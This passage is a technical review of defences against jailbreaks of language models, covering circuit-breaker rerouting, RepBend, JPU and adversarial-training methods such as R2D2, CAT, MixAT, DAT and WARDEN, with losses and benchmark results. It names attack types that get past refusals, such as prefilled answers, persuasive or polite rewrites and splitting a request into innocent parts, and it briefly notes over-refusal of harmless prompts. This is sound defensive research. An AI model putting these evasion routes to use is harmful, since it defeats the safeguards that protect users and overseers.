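Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other has trainable adapters. Both read the same text, and the losses compare their activations at layers 10 and 20. If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, the rerouting loss on harmful text is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (|h||h′|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. On the retain set, the loss is simply the distance between the activations:

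L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

Suppose the original activation is (1, 0). The table gives the loss for several new activations, depending on which set the text came from.

| New activation | Loss on circuit breaker text | Loss on retain text |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 9 |

An orthogonal activation has a loss of zero, so minimising the loss does not require turning it any further. Without ReLU, the loss would keep falling until the activation pointed in the opposite direction. The last row shows that stretching an activation without turning it leaves the loss unchanged, because the cosine does not depend on length.

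The total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and the two weights change during training. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3, so the weights on rerouting and retention start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and end at 5 and 5. Early training moves the harmful activations with little constraint from the retention term, and later training does more to repair the damage to harmless ones. For Mistral, they set α to 5, which halves all these weights.

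Neither loss specifies what the model should write once its activations have moved. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes the new activations as lying off the data manifold, outside the region that normal text produces. The later layers then tend to turn them into nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest that future versions could move harmful activations towards a refusal direction or the end-of-answer token. They also found that the activation vectors often became much longer when the circuit breaker took effect, so developers could use a probe to detect this and replace the nonsense with a proper message.

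An older unlearning method, RMU, pushes harmful activations towards a fixed random vector instead. It failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral it gave a lower average attack success rate than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but also lower conversation quality. Orthogonality is probably a good compromise between safety and ability. The training may also need adjusting for other models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* used 500 steps in its own implementation because the 150 that Zou and colleagues used were too few for the models it studied.

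### Rerouting compared with R2D2

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench requests, both plainly worded and under nine kinds of attack, and checked the judge's decisions by hand. They used none of the attacks in training, but they chose the training settings by replaying stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely unseen.

The main model for comparison was R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained against optimised strings of characters. Every row of the table except the last shows attack success rates in per cent. MT-Bench is a benchmark in which a language model grades conversational answers out of 10.

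| | Mistral-7B Instruct | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Optimised string | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Attacker supplies the answer's opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

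R2D2 resisted optimised strings, which it had been trained against, and translated requests better than the rerouted model did. The rerouted model resisted the other eight attacks better, often by a wide margin. The gap was largest for an attack that reuses prompts developed against another model, which succeeded 68.7% of the time against R2D2 and 17.5% against the rerouted model. It was second largest for attacks that supply the opening of the answer. This fits the theory well, since such attacks skip the point at which a model would normally refuse.

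The table compares R2D2 with the rerouted model, but the two models also differ in their chat training. Mazeika and colleagues started R2D2 from the base version of Mistral-7B, before any chat training, and trained it on conversations using the code for another chat model, Zephyr 7B. They say Zephyr is the natural comparison. Zou and colleagues started from Mistral's own chat model and have no Zephyr column. Some of the difference between R2D2 and the rerouted model must therefore come from the chat training, but these results don't show how much.

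The MT-Bench scores are particularly hard to interpret because Mazeika and colleagues give Mistral-7B Instruct 6.5, not 7.60. Adversarial training therefore appears to lower the score by 0.5 points in their paper and by 1.6 in the other paper. R2D2 also scored slightly higher than Mistral Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but more than 20 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This pattern seems more likely to come from different chat training than from general damage.

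Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, later tested the public versions of both models on eight attack benchmarks. Average attack success was 23.1% for R2D2 and 11.7% for the rerouted Mistral. R2D2 did better on three benchmarks, including a collection of ready-made jailbreaks that succeeded 3.5% of the time against R2D2 and 24.3% against the rerouted model. The averages support the overall ranking, though the rerouted model's lead is smaller. Because the two models had different starting models, separating the effects of the methods would require applying both to the same chat model.

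The before-and-after results avoid this problem. Rerouting reduced average attack success on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also trained a version on examples of function calls, which let a model take actions such as sending an email. On 100 harmful requests, when the tester forced Llama-3 to begin by naming a function, the share of harmful actions fell from 82% to 14%. Another model, Cygnet, reached 0.8% average attack success on the text tests, but it combines rerouting with other methods, so its result is weak evidence about rerouting alone.

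### The need for a list of harms

To test how well the training generalises, Zou and colleagues divided the circuit breaker data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. Its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar the tested harm was to those in training. A model trained on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalised better than one trained only on cybercrime. The Mistral-7B version seemed less sensitive to changes of category, and Zou and colleagues call it "relatively robust" to them.

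Rerouting requires developers to list the harms they want to prevent, but not every attack that could elicit them. This is an advantage because harms change more slowly than jailbreaks. However, a developer who forgets a category may leave a gap that ordinary safety tests miss, especially if the tests come from the same list. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) similarly criticises circuit breakers because their results depend heavily on datasets prepared in advance. Its method looks for safety-related activations that a weakly aligned model already has and moves the model's activations towards them.

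Some requests do not fit on a list of harmful behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues left what they call dual-intent behaviours out of HarmBench where they could. Their example is writing encryption functions, which both security engineers and ransomware developers need. The output may be the same for both, so a defence aimed at the output can either block both or help both. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to content that a model should never produce, and to single-turn conversations. Their argument is persuasive within those limits, but much potential misuse falls outside them. For instance, an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions might never trigger the representations that the training disabled.

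### Changing the distance or the target

Several later methods keep the idea of moving harmful activations but define the movement differently. Yousefpour and colleagues' method, RepBend, borrows the vector differences used in steering and puts them into a training loss:

L = ½‖v_s‖₂ − α‖v_u‖₂ − β·C + γ·K

Here v_s is the change in activations on safe text, which includes refusals of harmful requests, and v_u is the change on unsafe text. C is the average cosine similarity between the new activations for different harmful requests. K measures how far the model's token probabilities on safe text have moved from the originals. Training therefore keeps safe activations close to their original values, changes unsafe ones, makes the activations for different harmful requests more alike so that the model refuses them consistently, and preserves ordinary answers.

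RepBend uses straight-line distance where rerouting uses the cosine. In the earlier example, moving from (1, 0) to (10, 0) does not reduce the rerouting loss, but it greatly reduces the RepBend loss. However, −α‖v_u‖₂ has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by pushing activations further away. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that developers therefore have to choose carefully when to stop training. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to the weights on the four terms.

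On the eight attack benchmarks, the average attack success rate against models trained with RepBend was 3.25% for Mistral-7B and 3.13% for Llama-3-8B. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own rerouted models on the same data, the rates were 19.2% and 8.6%. RepBend did especially well against attacks that optimise the input vectors directly. However, models trained with it can still produce gibberish, and they can relearn harmful content if fine-tuned on unsafe data.

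Reports disagree on how much RepBend reduces a model's abilities. Yousefpour and colleagues report that Llama-3's average over eight capability benchmarks fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. Simko and colleagues tested the public RepBend model and found that its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75% to 49%, while the public rerouted model stayed at 75%. A 26-point loss on one of eight benchmarks would by itself lower the average by more than three points, so the two reports are hard to reconcile unless gains on other benchmarks partly offset the loss or the test settings differed.

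Simko and colleagues' own method uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances. For harmful text it is

L = ReLU(d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

where c is the mean of the new harmful activations in the batch, d is a distance and m a margin. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to c than to its old position h by at least m, so training has no reason to keep pushing. A matching loss for benign text keeps activations near their old positions and away from c. Simko and colleagues argue that neither rerouting nor RepBend explicitly separates the new benign activations from the new harmful ones. *X-Boundary* (2025) tackles the same problem in defending against jailbreaks spread over several turns. Without an explicit boundary, its models treated some safe activations as harmful because they lay close to harmful ones.

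A strong version of the optimised-string attack on Llama-3 succeeded 13.75% of the time with rerouting, 11.25% with RepBend and 0% with the triplet loss. Each figure comes from 80 requests, so the true rate for the triplet loss could still be nearly 4%. The triplet model kept almost all of its mathematical ability, at 74%. Simko and colleagues found that Mistral-7B remained more vulnerable than Llama-3.

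Simko and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of judge matters when testing these defences. When they attacked the rerouted Llama-3 through its input vectors and kept the most harmful answer from six configurations, HarmBench's judge counted 90% of attacks as successful, while a StrongREJECT classifier counted 29%. They think HarmBench's judge relies too much on the opening words and can label an answer harmful even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers often produce such answers.

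### Cutting or redirecting a whole pathway

Rerouting changes activations at chosen layers, regardless of which parts of the network produced them. Other researchers have tried to find and disable the connections that carry harmful computation. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, did this to stop GPT-2 Small, an early language model, from writing toxic text. Their method is quite different from the later circuit breakers, despite the similar name.

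They drew the model as a graph of 158 nodes, made up of its input, its output and the components within its layers, with 11,611 connections between them. Each connection received a weight w between 0 and 1, and the receiving component saw

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

where v is the normal signal and μ a replacement, either zero or the signal's average value. Training adjusted only these weights. It looked for a mask that made the model worse at predicting toxic forum posts while keeping its predictions of ordinary text accurate, with a growing penalty on the number of cuts. Li and colleagues then rounded each weight to 0 or 1 and removed the chosen connections whenever the model ran. Since the original weights stay as they are, this is a runtime intervention.

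Cutting 12 connections reduced the average toxicity score on the most provocative prompts from 0.944 to 0.567, with almost no effect on ordinary text. Fine-tuning the whole model for the same goal reduced the score to 0.008. But fine-tuning also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage, while the cuts hardly affected this ability. Zou and colleagues mention this work as an example of why they preferred to act on representations.

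Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, redirect harmful pathways instead of cutting them. They first studied a model after unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove harmful knowledge. Successful jailbreaks mostly used parameters in the middle layers that unlearning had not changed, then joined the usual harmful pathways in later layers. Erasing a fixed set of parameters had therefore left other ways to reach the same answers.

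JPU, short for jailbreak path unlearning, repeats three steps:

1. Draw prompts from a store of jailbreaks, keep those that the current model fails to refuse, and generate variations of them.
2. Trace backwards from the token "Sure", a common opening for a compliant answer, to find the connections that contribute most to it. Subtract each connection's contribution on ordinary text and select those with the highest remaining scores.
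3. Train the selected connections to produce a refusal and to bring the activations close to a safe reference point, while training the model as a whole to keep its ordinary abilities.

The choice of connections seems to matter, because the defence lost most of its effect when Wang and colleagues selected the same number of connections at random. Restricting the method to the last four layers also weakened it, and the average success rate of three attacks rose from 6.5% to 10.8%.

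On a large mixed set of jailbreaks, attack success against Llama-2-7B was 21.2% without a defence, 11.2% with circuit breakers and 4.4% with JPU. The gains were smaller on Llama-3-8B, where the rates were 16.4%, 14.8% and 12.2%. JPU also reduced false refusals on XSTest, from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% on Llama-3. However, five of the six attack families in the mixed set also supplied material for JPU's training store, and the harmful requests came from the same collection of 50. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence of how JPU handles new attacks. A more informative test used an attack that was not in the store and only changes how the model samples its tokens. It succeeded against Llama-2 19% of the time without a defence, 10% with circuit breakers and 1% with JPU.

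JPU depends on known attacks, whereas rerouting was attractive because it did not. Wang and colleagues found that training worked better with a store of jailbreaks that they kept updating against the current model than with a fixed store, even when the fixed store was more varied. Their training loop is therefore a form of adversarial training.

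## Training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training is built around updating the attacks as the model improves, which is also the idea behind JPU's store of jailbreaks.

The main argument for adversarial training is that it directly optimises something close to the defender's goal. It lowers the loss on the worst input the algorithm can find, and attackers will be looking for the worst input too. It doesn't depend on finding a direction that controls refusal, as steering does, or on harmful texts sharing internal states, as rerouting does.

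Adversarial training also has a record outside language models. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) write in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that it has consistently improved robustness, citing work on image classifiers. Shah and colleagues call it the basic defence, but describe the robustness of image models as largely unsolved after a decade.

### The inner and outer steps

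The objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is an input, y is the correct output, δ is a change to the input, T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer step keeps that δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

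If the inner step always found the true maximum, a low loss there would guarantee a loss at least as low for every other allowed change to that input. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the inputs in the training set and the changes in T(x). In practice, the search finds a change that gives a high loss, but can't prove that it is the worst one. Most of the methods below are meant to fix one of these weaknesses.

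With images, T(x) usually contains small changes to the pixels, and an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label. A jailbreak must elicit a particular harmful answer, so adversarial training for language models uses a targeted inner step that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a loss that makes both steps easy to follow:

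L = log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Harmful answer | Refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |
| After the inner step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.79 |
| After an outer step, with the same δ | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.29 |

The inner step raises the loss from −0.92 to 1.79 by finding a perturbation that makes the harmful answer six times as likely as the refusal. The outer step changes the weights to make that perturbation less effective. The next inner step searches for a new perturbation against the updated model.

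The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the harmful answer had a probability of 0.0001 and the refusal 0.001, the loss would be −2.30, even though the model would almost always write something else, possibly nonsense. Hu and colleagues weight the two halves of the loss separately, and for Qwen2.5-14B the refusal got more than twice the weight of the harmful answer. They also add a term that keeps the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations close to that of the original model.

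### Searching over text

Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2, which runs a text attack inside the training loop. Here T(x) contains strings of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and finding one good string for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Running that search from scratch at every update would be impractical, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually:

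1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of the search on each, against the current model.
2. Update the model to make a fixed refusal more likely on those prompts and the harmful answers less likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The finished model had an attack success rate of 5.9% against optimised strings, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The search could no longer find strings that made the harmful answers likely. This is consistent with robustness, although a failed search doesn't prove that no such string exists.

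R2D2 improved robustness less against attacks unlike the one used in its training, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack. Their method was slow, which made adding more attacks unattractive.

### Searching over vectors

Xhonneux and colleagues moved the search from text to embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. In their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, T(x) allows a small change to each token's embedding:

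‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Gradients directly indicate how to change a vector, so ten steps are enough for each search. The researchers calculated that a full training run needed about 1/300 of the computation R2D2 did.

Most of the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any token, so no user could type them. The method therefore helps only if resistance to these vectors carries over to inputs that users can type. It seemed to on Zephyr-7B, where an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. But the same attack often succeeded against the versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT.

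Xhonneux and colleagues also changed how training suppresses the harmful answer. If p is that answer's probability, R2D2 minimises −log(1 − p), while CAT minimises log p. As p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, R2D2's term drops by only about 0.01, but CAT's drops by 4.6. CAT therefore keeps pushing the harmful answer down even when it is already unlikely, and Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to stop this going too far. When they tried R2D2's term in their own method, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

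They proposed a second method, CAPO, that needs no ordinary conversations in its training data. It starts from

h = log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x)] − log [p(harmful | x + δ) / p₀(harmful | x)]

where p₀ is the original model's probability without an attack. The quantity h measures how much more the new model favours refusal under attack than the original did without one. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so training aims for a fixed margin. With β = 0.25, the target is h = 2, which means that the ratio of refusal to harmful answer should be about 7.4 times the original ratio. Going past the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

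None of the three main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO. Each test used only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

The best evidence that the perturbations matter is an ablation on Gemma-2B, in which fine-tuning with the same data and loss but no perturbations did not improve robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under optimised strings. The correlation is not conclusive, because the p-value they report, 0.0075, is what a correlation that high gives with only four data points.

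### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the network's activations. Casper and colleagues proposed an untargeted version, in which the perturbation only has to make the model's normal answer less likely. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, this helped in some cases to remove hidden triggers that an attacker had planted by poisoning the training data.

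Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. They split the network into lower layers f and upper layers g, so that the perturbed model computes g(f(x) + δ). For a harmful completion r and a harmless one c, the inner step minimises

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the outer step minimises the same expression with r and c swapped:

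−log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

With the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.6 for the harmful completion and 0.1 for the harmless one, the outer loss is 2.30 + 0.92 = 3.22. The perturbation stands in for any prompt that might produce a similar internal state, so the developer doesn't need to find one.

An additional loss, calculated without perturbations, preserves the model's answers to benign requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that capable models kept more of their abilities when this loss penalised differences between the new model's token probabilities and the original's than when it trained the model on fixed answers.

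The outer loss contains the same −log(1 − p) term that Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't get to work. The term's effect evidently depends on the rest of the training set-up, so conclusions about one method may not apply to another.

### Starting from rewritten requests

Small perturbations leave a gap. A persuasive rewrite of a harmful request may use quite different words, so its embeddings could lie far outside the ball of radius ε around the original. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, therefore start the vector search from rewritten requests. If R(x) is a set of rewrites and B(ε) the ball of allowed perturbations, the search covers

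T(x) = R(x) + B(ε)

so every rewrite has its own ball around it. A mixing parameter decides how often a batch starts from rewrites and how often from the plain requests. Another language model can produce the rewrites cheaply in advance, while gradients do the rest.

Dékány and colleagues compared this with DualAT, which alternates between training on unperturbed rewrites and training on perturbed versions of the original requests.

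They also proposed a stricter way to score defences, which counts a request as broken if at least one attack in the set succeeds on it. If three attacks each break 10% of requests, this worst-case rate could be from 10% to 30%, depending on how many of the same requests they break. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Zephyr-7B.

| Training | Persuasive rewriting | Optimised string | At least one of seven tests |
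|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Rewrites only | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Training on rewrites protects the model against rewrites but leaves it vulnerable to optimised strings, and CAT does the reverse. Using both reduces the worst-case rate from at least 70% to under 25%, a large effect even with only 40 test requests. The evidence for perturbing the rewrites is weaker, because DualAT and MixAT differ by three requests. Adding optimised strings to the training reduced the rate further but took about eight times as much computation.

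These tests also cast doubt on some earlier comparisons. Dékány and colleagues tested the public R2D2 and CAT models with the repeated-rewriting attack, which succeeded 7.5% of the time against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues had found the opposite order, 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT, using the same kind of attack on models trained from the same base. Different attack settings or chat formatting probably explain much of the difference, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 behaves very differently with and without its chat template. Neither result is a good basis for ranking the two methods on this attack.

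Retraining a model with the same method can affect its robustness as much as the choice of method. For 40.0% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against the public Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training. The figure was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues retrained the model themselves.

### Covering natural phrasings

While chatting with R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but would answer a harmful request if the user began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse blunt commands. A better search around each training request would be unlikely to fix this, because the data lacked the polite versions.

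Hu and colleagues built a method to address this problem. They define the population robust risk as the average worst-case loss over all the requests and harmful answers that occur in natural language. Training can only minimise the empirical robust risk, which is the same average over a finite dataset. A model can therefore remain vulnerable because the inner step failed to find the worst perturbation of a training request, or because the dataset contained nothing like the attacker's request. They argue that research has concentrated on improving the inner step, while models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it.

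An optimised string usually exploits quirks of one model and works poorly on others, whereas a natural phrasing that works on one model tends to work on many, since they all learned from much the same text. Hu and colleagues wanted a wide variety of natural phrasings as training data.

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate training requests. An ordinary language model learns which answers follow a request, but a diffusion language model learns about requests and answers jointly, so it can also generate requests that are likely to accompany a given answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour in their training set and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were defending, which gave them 1,600 in total. They then ran continuous adversarial training on those requests, fixing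 the number of search steps instead of limiting the size of the perturbation.

An ablation on Llama-3-8B separates the effect of the generated requests from that of the perturbations. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent, on 100 requests.

| | Perturbations only (CAT) | Generated requests only | Both (DAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Random variations of the prompt | 0 | 88 | 0 |
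| Requests from the diffusion model | 88 | 23 | 32 |
| At least one of five attacks | 88 | 88 | 36 |

When either half of DAT is used alone, one attack still succeeds 88% of the time. The full method is slightly weaker against some individual attacks, but its worst-case attack success rate is far lower, and also lower than that of the other defences in the study. This result strongly supports treating poor search and poor coverage as separate problems.

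Hu and colleagues then varied the number of generated requests per behaviour. Increasing it from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest test attack from 54% to 22%, while compliance with XSTest's safe prompts stayed at around 40%. The benefit also depended on the quality of the requests, not just their number. With the 16 least effective requests per behaviour, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than with a single effective one.

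The main DAT model also used 16 requests per behaviour, but the same attack succeeded against it 32% of the time, rather than 22%. It complied with 46% of the safe prompts, so the ablation models' settings may have favoured refusal slightly more.

A bigger reservation is that the strongest test attack also draws its requests from a diffusion model. The test took its harmful behaviours from a different benchmark, but the style of the requests was presumably familiar. The experiment shows that more samples from a generator help against that generator's output. It is less clear whether they help as much against phrasings from other sources, and the five attacks didn't include past-tense requests or translations, the examples that motivated the work.

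### The bound behind DAT

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their training objective can be from the real one:

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

R_pop is the population robust risk, and R_diff is the same risk with the diffusion model supplying the requests. The loss must always lie between −M and M. ε measures how far the diffusion model's requests differ from natural ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of requests, calculated for each harmful answer and then averaged over harmful answers.

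With M = 3 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.6. With ε = 1, the bound is 6, which holds for any two numbers between −3 and 3. The result is therefore informative only if the diffusion model imitates natural language well. If it never produced phrasings that make up 30% of natural requests, ε would be at least 0.3.

The key assumption is that ε is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure it. There are also differences between the theorem and the experiments:

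- The loss has to be bounded. Hu and colleagues note that clipping would ensure this, but in training they removed the cut-offs that CAT had used.
- The theorem covers all of the diffusion model's output. The experiments used the most effective 1.6% of it, which is a very different distribution, and the ablation suggests that this selection was important.
- Both risks are averages over requests. An attacker needs only one that works, and it may be so rare in natural language that it hardly affects the average.

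The bound gives a reason to expect better coverage to help. The evidence that it does help comes from the ablations.

### What the theory of continuous training proves

CAT's success raised the question of why perturbing embeddings during training should protect a model from adversarial text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, answer it for a much simpler model. The prompt is a list of N solved examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where each y is a linear function of x, followed by a new x. The model must infer the function to predict the missing y. An embedding matrix W transforms each x before it enters a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. This layer omits the usual nonlinearity.

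During training, an adversary changes each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, which plays the part of a string added to a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the test risk is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

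For a fixed W, a larger training perturbation makes the bound smaller. If the singular values are 1 and 2, the fraction is 17 when ε = 0, 8.5 when ε = 1 and 1 when ε = 2. Making the singular values more equal also makes the bound smaller. Replacing 1 and 2 with 1.5 and 1.5 reduces the fraction from 17 to 2 when ε = 0.

This proves that training in one space can give robustness in another, which wasn't obvious. But the proof applies to the solution of an easier training problem, in which an upper bound replaces the original loss, and it assumes a particular starting point for the weights. W is also learned in training, so changing ε could change its singular values too. The model in the proof doesn't include harmful requests or refusals. Fu and Wang argue that the embeddings, training goals and attacks in the two settings are similar enough for the result to explain CAT. That seems too strong,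 but the result makes CAT's success less surprising.

Fu and Wang summarise related results on in-context learning. Anwar and colleagues found that changing one example without any limit can force a transformer to make any prediction, so a guarantee has to restrict the attacker in some way. Kumano and colleagues showed that adversarially pre-trained transformers can stay robust on new tasks without further adversarial training. An earlier paper by Fu and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that training against short adversarial strings protects against much longer ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, describe this relationship as quadratic, so doubling the length used in training would roughly quadruple the length the model can withstand.

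The theory led Fu and Wang to a new method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the mean singular value of the model's embedding matrix. They tested it on six models. In the table, attack success is for optimised strings, and the win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older reference model, after correcting for length. All figures are percentages.

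| | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful but slightly less robust, while Llama-2 became more robust but slightly less useful. Llama-3.1 lost a third of its win rate and gained almost no robustness. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off overall, which is fair for some of the models.

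It's harder to attribute the results to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone should preserve more usefulness and give less robustness, which is what happened with Vicuna. When they varied β from 0.2 to 1, the results showed little consistent trend. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser's automatic rescaling cancels much of the effect of changing β. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

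### Giving hard examples more weight

All the methods so far average the adversarial loss over the training examples, so many easy successes can hide a few serious failures. WARDEN, from Zhang and colleagues, instead lets an adversary shift weight towards the examples with the highest losses, as long as the new weights stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of η from equal weights. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

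The problem reduces to minimising

λη + (λ + κ) · log[ mean of exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)) ]

over the model's weights and a single extra number λ ≥ 0, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and κ is a small constant for numerical stability. When training follows the gradient of this expression, example i counts in proportion to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)). Suppose a batch has four examples with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2.

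| λ + κ | Weight on the hard example | Weight on each easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.0003 |

A large λ gives the ordinary average, and a small one makes the model train almost entirely on its worst failure. Zhang and colleagues either train λ along with the model's weights or solve for the best value in each batch. WARDEN doesn't change the search for perturbations, so developers can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

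Reweighting helped most where the original method was weakest. On Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, the average attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6% when Zhang and colleagues solved for λ in each batch, and to 38.6% when the model learned λ. Keeping λ fixed gave 53.6% in their ablation, which was worse than no reweighting. Setting η too high also made the model less robust, probably because training then concentrated on too few examples.

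Some of the other gains are hard to separate from noise. MixAT's average on Zephyr-7B fell from 1.25% to zero, but the test used only 40 requests. On Llama-3-8B, WARDEN reduced CAT's average from 6.25% to 4.5%, but the public CAT model scored 1.25%, so two training runs of CAT differed by more than WARDEN's improvement. WARDEN can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. With WARDEN, CAPO's average on Zephyr-7B fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%.

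WARDEN can shift weight only among examples already in the training data. If the data contain no polite requests, changing λ won't add them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks. DAT addresses that gap by generating new requests. Since WARDEN leaves the rest of the training unchanged, developers could probably apply it to those requests as well.

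## Methods that combine adversarial training with control of activations

Latent adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations of a model's activations without using what researchers know about refusal. Steering uses that knowledge, but usually involves no search for inputs that would defeat it. Several groups have combined the two methods, and their work has led to a third view, that adversarial training and steering act on the same internal mechanism and work best together.

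If a jailbreak works by pushing a model's activations away from refusal, steering can reverse the push while the model runs, and adversarial training can teach the model to refuse despite it. Knowing the direction of the push should then reduce the compute needed for training, and searching for new pushes should make steering more robust.

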